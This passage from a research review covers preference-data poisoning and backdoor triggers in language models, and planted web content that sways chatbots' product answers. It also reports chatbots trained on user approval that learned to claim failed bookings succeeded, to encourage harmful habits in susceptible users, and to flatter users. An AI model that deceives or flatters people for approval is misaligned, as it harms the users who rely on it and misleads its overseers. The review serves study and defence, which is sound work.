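The false votes had an effect in this experiment because the honest votes covered unrelated subjects. In the earlier example of coffee and tea, 10,000 honest votes almost cancelled 50 false ones because they were all about the same two drinks. An attacker should therefore find it easier to plant a claim about an obscure product than about a subject on which many people vote. This difference also helps to explain why 100 votes had an effect here, when the bound from Nika and colleagues gave about 72,000 for a similar amount of honest data. Another reason is that the bound was for imposing a complete policy rather than a single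 claim.

The training method made a large difference. With DPO and the same 200 false records, the researchers report 11% on the two-option test and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below KTO's 65%. A real company might also notice one account casting hundreds of votes on a single topic, all after similar instructions to choose at random. The experiments included no such check.

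### How damage grows with the share of false preferences

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studied a more powerful attacker, who can edit both the questions and the answers in part of a preference dataset. The study tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In the first attack, the researchers altered 3% of the pairs in a public dataset of human preferences. They added a trigger, a short everyday question, to the end of the user's message and had another model rewrite the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They then trained each model with DPO and compared it with a version trained on clean data.

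When the trigger was present, the chosen subject appeared between 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5-9B) and 82 percentage points (Qwen-1.5-14B) more often, averaged over the four subjects. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the increase fell from 2.3 points to 0.7 as model size grew.

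The second attack swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of another dataset, again with a trigger. It lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores by at most 12. In both attacks, the models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla it was:

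ln f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

Here f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoned share written as a decimal, so 3% is 0.03. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4.2.

| Poisoned share | Answers that mention Tesla, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

In Fu and colleagues' formula, the first 0.1% of poisoned data barely affects a model, and most of the damage comes after 3%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model.

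The formula is only a rough guide. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, it gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a 3% share. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it gives about 6%, whereas the increase in the main test was 65 points.

The theory of preference training also predicts roughly exponential growth at low shares of false votes, but slower growth than in *PoisonBench*. In the coffee and tea example with β at 0.1, each added percentage point of false votes multiplies the odds by about 1.2. One likely reason for the difference is that clean pairs in *PoisonBench* rarely contain the trigger.

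Results with other triggers support this explanation. Across eight triggers, Llama-3-8B's rate of mentioning Tesla rose by between 5 and 97 points. Odd phrases unrelated to the rest of the message worked best. A common polite word, which clean messages probably also contain, raised the rate by only 7 points.

Some triggers also worked in forms absent from the training data. The researchers labelled clean examples with the years 2022 and 2023 and poisoned ones with 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 with the clean years and 27 with the poisoned ones. It was also low with 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which had not appeared in training. A defender who removed only the exact triggers found in the data could therefore miss related ones.

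Wu and colleagues, who studied poisoned benchmarks, followed up on this work in 2026. They adapted the same training process and poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer was negative about AI. On new questions about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

These effects are small for the amount of poisoned data, yet both models had learned the planted preference. After training, they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. The effects may be small because DPO rewards the gap between two answers, which a model can widen by making the rejected answer less likely, without writing the preferred one often. *LLM Hypnosis* found a similar difference between choosing a false answer from two options and producing it unprompted.

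### Approval from susceptible users

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from votes when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. After each round of KTO, the updated chatbot talked to more simulated users, whose ratings were used in the next round.

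In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking software always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. In another setting, users wanted support for habits such as drug use and approved when they got it. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage these habits.

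The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible, meaning that these users approved of harmful encouragement. The rest gave better ratings to good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else. It used cues in the users' descriptions to tell them apart, and the effect remained when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

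The preference formula helps explain why the other 98% offered no protection. It applies separately to each prompt, so when a prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, the model learns to give the answer that similar people approve of. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that is triggered by the user's character and that no attacker planted.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Mixing in conventional safety data reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot still discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

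Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The main uncertainty is the simulated users, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such people, but not how common they are or how they would vote on a real service. For evidence from real raters, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

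### Training for sales, elections and engagement

A business may care more about sales than about thumbs up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for every product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them, and the model trained on the message most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

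The table shows results for the second version. A win rate of 50% against the untrained model would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
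| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, false messages became more common in five of the six cases. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

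The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% is also a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. Qwen became slightly more misleading in sales while gaining almost nothing, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

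The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of false posts nearly tripled. Selecting the audience's preferred post from each pair can at most double the frequency of a rare trait, even if the audience always prefers posts with that trait. Qwen therefore seems to have done more than copy the winning posts. It may have learned a more vivid, detailed style that led to further errors.

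In the only check that involved people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This is very close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness was not just a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. The check did not test whether false claims caused the preference.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers have tested one form of skewed feedback, sycophancy, directly against theory. Shapira and colleagues predicted that training would increase it on the roughly 30–40% of their questions where reward models favoured agreement, and reduce it on the others. In some of the questions the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer.

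In the main test, an existing chatbot wrote several answers to each question without further training, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Choosing from more answers puts more weight on the reward, much as harder training does.

As predicted, when the number of candidate answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. The researchers had measured the reward model's preference on answers from a different model, so the result did not depend on reusing the same answers. They also found that a chatbot was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning with a reward model than before it. These tests confirm the direction of the effect but not the size that the formula predicts.

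The theory also predicts that sycophancy will grow most when the model is undecided. The size of the shift depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the model's initial probability of agreeing. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%, so a model that is confident of the right answer should change little.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that it also matters who rates the answers. If a question contains a mistake, the person who wrote it may believe the mistake and so reward a model for repeating it. Independent raters would be less likely to do this. If that is right, training on users' thumbs up should produce more sycophancy than training on hired raters' choices, but the researchers did not test this. The conjecture is relevant to OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy incident, which the company linked to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

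### A taste for familiar text

Raters can also skew a model by favouring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found this tendency, called typicality bias, in existing preference datasets. They argue that it plays a central part in mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time even when many answers would be acceptable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which describes the evidence in more detail, annotators tended to prefer the answers to which an untuned model assigned a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct.

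Training can magnify a slight preference among raters. Suppose a model starts stories in two equally good ways, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If raters choose the more familiar opening 51% of the time, training at β = 0.1 raises that opening's share from 60% to 69%. If they choose it 55% of the time, its share rises to 92%. The bias favours whatever the model already writes most, so it adds to the existing imbalance. Collecting more votes does not help, because a reward model that learns the raters' preferences perfectly also learns their preference for familiar openings.

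*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. The study attributes this narrowing to the training that turns a model into an assistant, of which learning from raters' preferences is only one part.

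*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that separated the stages of that training. Fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, and DPO reduced it. After the full training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test each produced answers that all had the same meaning. This uniformity can be desirable for factual questions, which often have only one right answer, but not for story requests.

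Narrow writing also has causes other than preference votes. Hamilton and Mimno, also cited there, investigated why models so often write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that some models lose most of their variety during fine-tuning on examples and others during DPO. On some tasks, models' output was more varied than the human writing or other data they were meant to match.

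## Field evidence: tests on live services and measured manipulation

A test on a live service includes the filters, competing pages and real users that a laboratory test leaves out. But testers have much less control because the company may change its software during the test, and outsiders can rarely see why a recommendation appeared. The earliest tests described here date from 2013 and targeted recommenders and a search engine.

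### False histories in real accounts

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) attacked one person at a time, whereas fake profiles can change what a recommender shows to many people. When someone opened the attacker's web page, hidden code made their browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon. The service recorded videos, searches or products that the person had never chosen and personalised its results to match.

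| Target | What counted as success | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | A promoted video among the suggestions | Beside all 114 test videos, for each of 100 channels | Not measured |
| YouTube, 22 volunteers | A promoted video beside each of three videos they chose | 14 volunteers (64%) | Not measured |
| Google, recent searches | A page rose within the top ten or entered it | 729 of 2,136 pages (34%) | At most ten minutes or four searches |
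| Google, long-term history | The same, and still true after 20 unrelated searches | 931 of 15,979 pages (6%) | 72 of 100 successful pages stayed up after 60 more searches |
| Amazon, best-sellers | The product appeared on the user's home page | About 78% of 3,200 products | Until newer activity replaced it |

One of the YouTube tests had a proper control group. The researchers uploaded two new videos and had volunteers watch one after the other, about 65 times in all, so that YouTube would link them. A false view of the first video then made YouTube suggest the second video in the top position beside 80 of the 114 test videos. The control group, new accounts without the false view, never received the suggestion.

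The test on the 22 volunteers was weaker because the researchers did not report what the volunteers had seen before the attack. However, YouTube was unlikely to suggest the promoted channel without the attack, since its videos averaged only about 2,000 views. Long viewing histories seemed to give some protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past views still showed a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

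For the long-term Google result, the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and counted a success if any one of them worked. Even by this lenient measure, only 80 of the 11,020 pages that started outside the top ten got into it. On Amazon, attacks succeeded less often for products that few people bought, because the site had fewer links between them and other products.

Xing and colleagues called their attacks fragile because each company could block them with fairly simple changes, so the results describe the services as they were in 2013. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in 2026 work similarly, in that visiting someone else's page plants a preference in the user's own account.

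### False visits on five websites

Many sites recommend items that visitors to the current item also viewed. For *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) wrote software that repeatedly opened a target item and a chosen neighbour in the same browser session. They ran it for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they tried to get 20 items into their neighbours' recommendation lists and to push 20 others out.

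On YouTube, the software made about 2,400 false joint visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over the three weeks. More than half of the attacks on neighbouring videos succeeded. On average, the neighbours that now recommended a promoted video had over 600,000 views between them. These were past views, so the figure does not measure how many people saw the promoted video.

On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared on the pages of more than 20 others on average, even though each list had room for only three. A smaller share of the attacks worked on eBay. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers had to create ten accounts. It also hid each item's view count, which made it harder to calculate how many false visits an attack needed. The researchers paid about $10 a month for a service that disguised where the visits came from.

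The researchers did not report how often items they had not manipulated entered or left the same lists. This matters most for the attempts to push items out, since an item can drop off a short list for many other reasons. A separate YouTube test gives better evidence of cause and effect. Among 25 victim accounts that the researchers had created, the share that received the promoted video rose with the number of false visits, a pattern that random changes in the lists would not produce.

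Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on the deep-learning recommender that Google had recently described for YouTube. Their tests also changed what real visitors saw. The researchers kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

### Invented facts in chatbots' answers

The team that tested research agents with GeoStorm chose not to publish false content on the live web. Some journalists and marketers have published such content, mostly on subjects where a false answer would do little harm.

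In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It put Germain first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. In an interview for Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of them as real.

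The hot-dog page had almost no competition. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data showed practically no searches on the subject. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her first in a later contest, the chatbot she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain thought this was mainly because other pages, including his own BBC article, had by then repeated his claim. The BBC article said the claim was false, so exposing a hoax may sometimes help keep it in circulation.

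Neither hoax had a formal control. No chatbot could have learned of the contest from anyone but Germain, but chatbots also make things up, especially when a question assumes something false. A test therefore needs to record their answers before anyone plants false information.

For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) created a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and put 56 questions to eight AI products. He works for Ahrefs, which sells software for monitoring how AI tools describe brands. Many of the questions assumed something false, for example that a celebrity had endorsed the brand. Before he had planted any false stories, Perplexity got about 40% of the questions wrong, partly because it confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. The two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 correctly.

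He then published three false accounts of the company, on a blog, Reddit and Medium, and asked the same questions again. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37–39% of their answers, and the two versions of ChatGPT did so in less than 7%. Claude kept replying that the brand did not exist. Gemini's change is the clearest sign of an effect, because its earlier answers had expressed doubt that the brand was real. For Perplexity, some of the planted claims may have replaced errors it would have made anyway.

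The Medium article was the most effective of the three. It was presented as an investigation, and it corrected some of the blog's false claims but added other false ones, including claims about a founder and a warehouse in Portland. Several products then relied on it more than on the company's own FAQ. The FAQ contained mostly denials of rumours and refusals to give figures, while the article included exact production numbers.

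Makosiewicz added the official list at the same time as the false stories, so the test cannot separate their effects. The list may have protected ChatGPT, which cited it in 84% of its answers. He also graded the answers himself, and few real customers would ask so many leading questions.

### A deodorant that did not exist

A test in the summer of 2026 used questions closer to what ordinary shoppers ask. According to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, the marketer Deana Burke bought a web address for $11.25 and spent about an hour building a three-page site for Morrowen, an invented deodorant for sensitive skin. She published one post about it on Substack, a newsletter platform, and posted no fake reviews. She then left everything alone for 30 days.

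With web search on, ChatGPT named Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. It did not name the brand with web search off, so the recommendation almost certainly came from the planted pages rather than the model's training. Morrowen did not appear in answers to 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant was best. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it.

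Dataiads, a company that offers product-data services to online shops, reports that Burke had asked the three chatbots what to buy about 8,700 times before creating the brand. For natural deodorant, 81% of the answers named an established brand, Native. After the test, Native was still the first brand named in 99 of 180 answers to the broader questions. This resembles the result from the FORGE benchmark, where invented brands had the least effect when models already named the same real brands.

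Accounts of the test differ. Dataiads puts the first appearance at about day 21 and the four answers after a month, while it-daily puts both at three weeks. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says that other language models recommended the brand too, which contradicts both fuller accounts.

Four answers are also too few to establish a rate. Even if ChatGPT named Morrowen only half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of it appearing in all four. The answers covered only two questions, and the user's account history may have affected them. Repeating the questions matters because chatbots are inconsistent. ConsumerAffairs describes a study of 11,573 AI answers in which about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked several major platforms the same question again.

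ConsumerAffairs also reports a test in which researchers gave nine models information about an invented company, and six recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude and Gemini may therefore have failed to mention Morrowen only because their searches did not find the site, and they might not have recognised it as fake if they had found it.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, chose a subject with more potential for harm. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screen use, and that in 2025 ChatGPT could suggest it to people who described sore eyes and pink eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she had made up a university and a researcher so the work would look credible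 to an AI system and to a person who did not check closely.

The false diagnosis persisted for months. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT called the disease made up on March 11, 2026, but still sometimes described it as a proposed subtype of a condition. Microsoft's Copilot called it "not widely recognized".

Osmanovic Thunström was interested in how false text gets into training data. A chatbot with web search could also have found the false material directly, in which case the error would be easier to correct.

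### Companies that ask to be remembered

People who manipulate AI systems for money do not publish their results, so evidence comes from whoever happens to see part of what they do. Microsoft collected its roughly 50 memory prompts from links in email traffic over 60 days. All of them came from real businesses, including a security vendor, and none from criminal hackers. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole advertising passages, including lists of product features.

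Free software and website plugins create the buttons that carry these prompts, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft attributes the method's rapid spread to these tools but gives no earlier count to show how fast it spread.

Microsoft invented a website and showed that one click could add it to an assistant's saved memory. It did not measure how many real users had such entries or whether the entries changed what they bought. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

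The total could be well above 50, because a search of email links misses any button whose link nobody emailed. The searches Microsoft recommends to security teams look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", so they would also miss a prompt that made the same request in other words.

Some companies influence assistants without hiding anything. Germain told Scientific American about a study of questions asking for the best product or service in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first among its competitors. Readers of the post would see who wrote it, but a chatbot's summary may not make that clear.

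### Fake shops in shopping answers

Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that a company called Podqi tested how chatbots answer questions about where to buy 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites that impersonated real retailers or sold knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Small brands were the most affected. Questions about a brand's regional website also produced more risky results than other questions.

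These percentages measure exposure, not deliberate manipulation of chatbots. Fraudsters also build fake shops to catch people who use ordinary search engines, and a chatbot may find these shops in its own search. The percentages also depend on the mix of questions, so they do not measure the risk in an average shopping conversation.

Android Authority, citing The Guardian and the scam-checking service Ask Silver, reports that copies of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Shoppers who ordered from the copies lost their money and exposed their payment details. The retailer had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer existed as a separate business, but shoppers kept looking for its old site.

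According to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, OpenAI permanently removed the sites that Ask Silver had flagged from ChatGPT's search index but did not say how it would keep out similar ones.

### Spam on Reddit

Reddit is an obvious place to plant comments. EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* cites an estimate by the marketing software company Semrush that Reddit appears in 11.3% of answers from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, more than any other site.

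The ban on new peptide and hormone posts at r/biohackers shows how hard it is to isolate manipulation. 404 Media reported that the moderators blamed spam from companies, a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* adds that they worried about the safety and sourcing of the products. The ban shows that the moderators considered the problem serious, but it doesn't show how many of the posts came from sellers. It also stops honest users from starting new discussions about peptides and hormones.

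Shanzila Ahmed of the marketing agency ReachLLM said that ChatGPT quickly quotes some of the agency's Reddit posts, while Reddit removes others immediately, according to TechCentral.ie. This supports the moderators' account that companies post with chatbots in mind. But ReachLLM sells this service and so has a reason to talk about its successes, and Ahmed gave no success rate.

Reddit published figures for the whole site in July 2026. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* lists three daily totals:

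- 23 million views of spam that Reddit blocked
- about 25,000 spam posts and comments that it caught
- nearly 2 million fake votes that it cancelled

PPC Land reports that Reddit's chief executive had already given the figures for views and votes the month before.

Reddit cancelled about 80 votes for every spam post or comment it caught. Votes affect how prominently Reddit displays a comment, so a marketer can promote a message without writing anything new, and removing spam posts alone would not stop this. However, the totals cover all spam and vote fraud, and Reddit did not report how much was meant to influence AI systems.

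Reddit also announced that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in the first quarter of 2026. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), EMARKETER and TechCentral.ie report this as a fall from the same period a year earlier, but Engadget reports it as a fall from the previous three months.

### Why the counts are uncertain

A platform can count only the manipulation it detects, so a rise in detections can come from a better filter or from more manipulation. Suppose marketers post 50,000 spam comments a day and a site catches 20,000 of them, or 40%. If the number caught rises to 25,000, the filter may have improved to catching 50%, and the number that gets through has fallen from 30,000 to 25,000. But marketers may instead be posting 62,500 comments while the filter still catches 40%, in which case the number that gets through has risen to 37,500.

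Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools rather than a meaningful increase in spam, The Star reported. That is plausible, since Reddit had started using language models to find coordinated behaviour that older systems missed. But the number of posts caught is not enough to confirm it, and a fall in users' exposure to spam is convincing only if the measurement includes spam that the filters failed to recognise. Having people examine a random sample of what users saw would be one way to check.

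Another method estimates the total amount of spam using two independent detectors. If one finds 100 spam comments, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the first detector found half of what the second one did. It probably found about half of all the spam, which puts the total near 200. The method underestimates the total if both detectors detect the same clumsy advertisements and miss the same fluent ones. This is a real risk with planted comments, which were more fluent than genuine ones in the WARP experiments.

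Counts can also be too high if a filter misclassifies enthusiastic customers as paid promoters and adds their honest comments to the total. The 2018 study of fraudulent reviews on Amazon and Yelp had this problem.

Victim reports overrepresent the crudest frauds because victims are more likely to notice them. People who pay a fake shoe shop find out when their order never arrives, but someone who buys a slightly worse deodorant because of a planted comment will probably never know.

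## Deployed systems shaped by honest but skewed feedback

In the best-known case of feedback changing a chatbot, the votes came from ordinary users saying what they liked, as far as anyone has reported. Better filters for spam and fake votes would not have prevented it.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

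OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A small change in the weights of such signals can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6 if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7 if they are 0.7 and 0.3. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

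| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

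OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in its user trials. It therefore evaluated the model partly by the same kind of approval it had just added to the model's training, so the trial was a poor way to discover that this approval was misleading. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

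OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

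OpenAI has confirmed that it used the thumbs signal in training and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but the causal link between the two is an inference. In the later account, OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the model with a version trained without the thumbs signal in either account. Laboratory studies make the explanation plausible, but they can't show how much of this change came from the thumbs signal.

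The accounts also leave it unclear whether using the votes in training was new. The earlier one describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of training, while the later one calls the reward signal an addition. OpenAI may already have been using the votes in some other way.

### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from users. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction received, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

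| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Honest feedback wrongly taught the chatbot to end conversations. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

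Because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the experiment shows that training on this feedback changed the chatbot's behaviour. The size of the smaller gain is less certain. Han and colleagues put it between about 1% and 19%, but that range is probably too narrow because they treated every prompt as independent, even though one person could send many. They also write that hearts increased while helpfulness and safety held up, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

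Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and it may exist because enthusiastic people both give hearts and come back. The test compared how many hearts each version received, so it doesn't show whether the extra hearts brought anyone back.

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's Claude chatbot had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or value judgements, or in which the person handed over a personal decision. An example of the latter is a user who has Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sends each one unchanged. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of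 thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was lower when users had acted on the replies and showed regret.

That pattern fits OpenAI's concern about short-term feedback, but the study was observational. People who seek this kind of help may give praise more readily. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give similar users different replies to the same request.

### Advertisements written for clicks

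The clearest case of user behaviour shaping generated text comes from advertising, where Meta could count the clicks of people who were not trying to rate anything. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that writes several versions of their text, and they choose which to run. The tool's first models imitated a curated set of example advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new model, AdLlama, trained on past clicks.

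Some advertisers had already tested several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience. This gave the researchers about 7 million pairs of texts in which one had drawn a higher share of clicks. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train AdLlama. The wording may not fully explain the difference in clicks, because Facebook's software optimises which text it shows and could have shown the two texts to somewhat different people.

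The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training AdLlama too much for high scores produced irrelevant or repetitive text. The researchers therefore stopped training earlier, choosing the point with a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

A ten-week trial from February to April 2024 randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. The click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a range of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the trial is better evidence that the rate rose than of how much it rose.

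Part of the gain may come from advertisers producing more versions of their ads, rather than from better wording. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, and Facebook's software favours the versions that perform best, so a larger choice could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. They did not study whether advertisements became more alike across the platform, and the results do not show whether the new texts were accurate. Accuracy matters because El and Zou's laboratory models tended to make more false claims when trained on simulated audiences' preferences. The control group also had an AI tool, so the trial does not compare AI-written advertisements with human-written ones.

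AdLlama learned from a single batch of old, human-written advertisements, so the trial shows the effect of only one round of feedback. If Meta trained later models on clicks on AdLlama's texts, the effect could grow or fade.

### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Clicks and likes have long shaped social media feeds. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for two minutes. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

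They recruited 806 US users and collected the top ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

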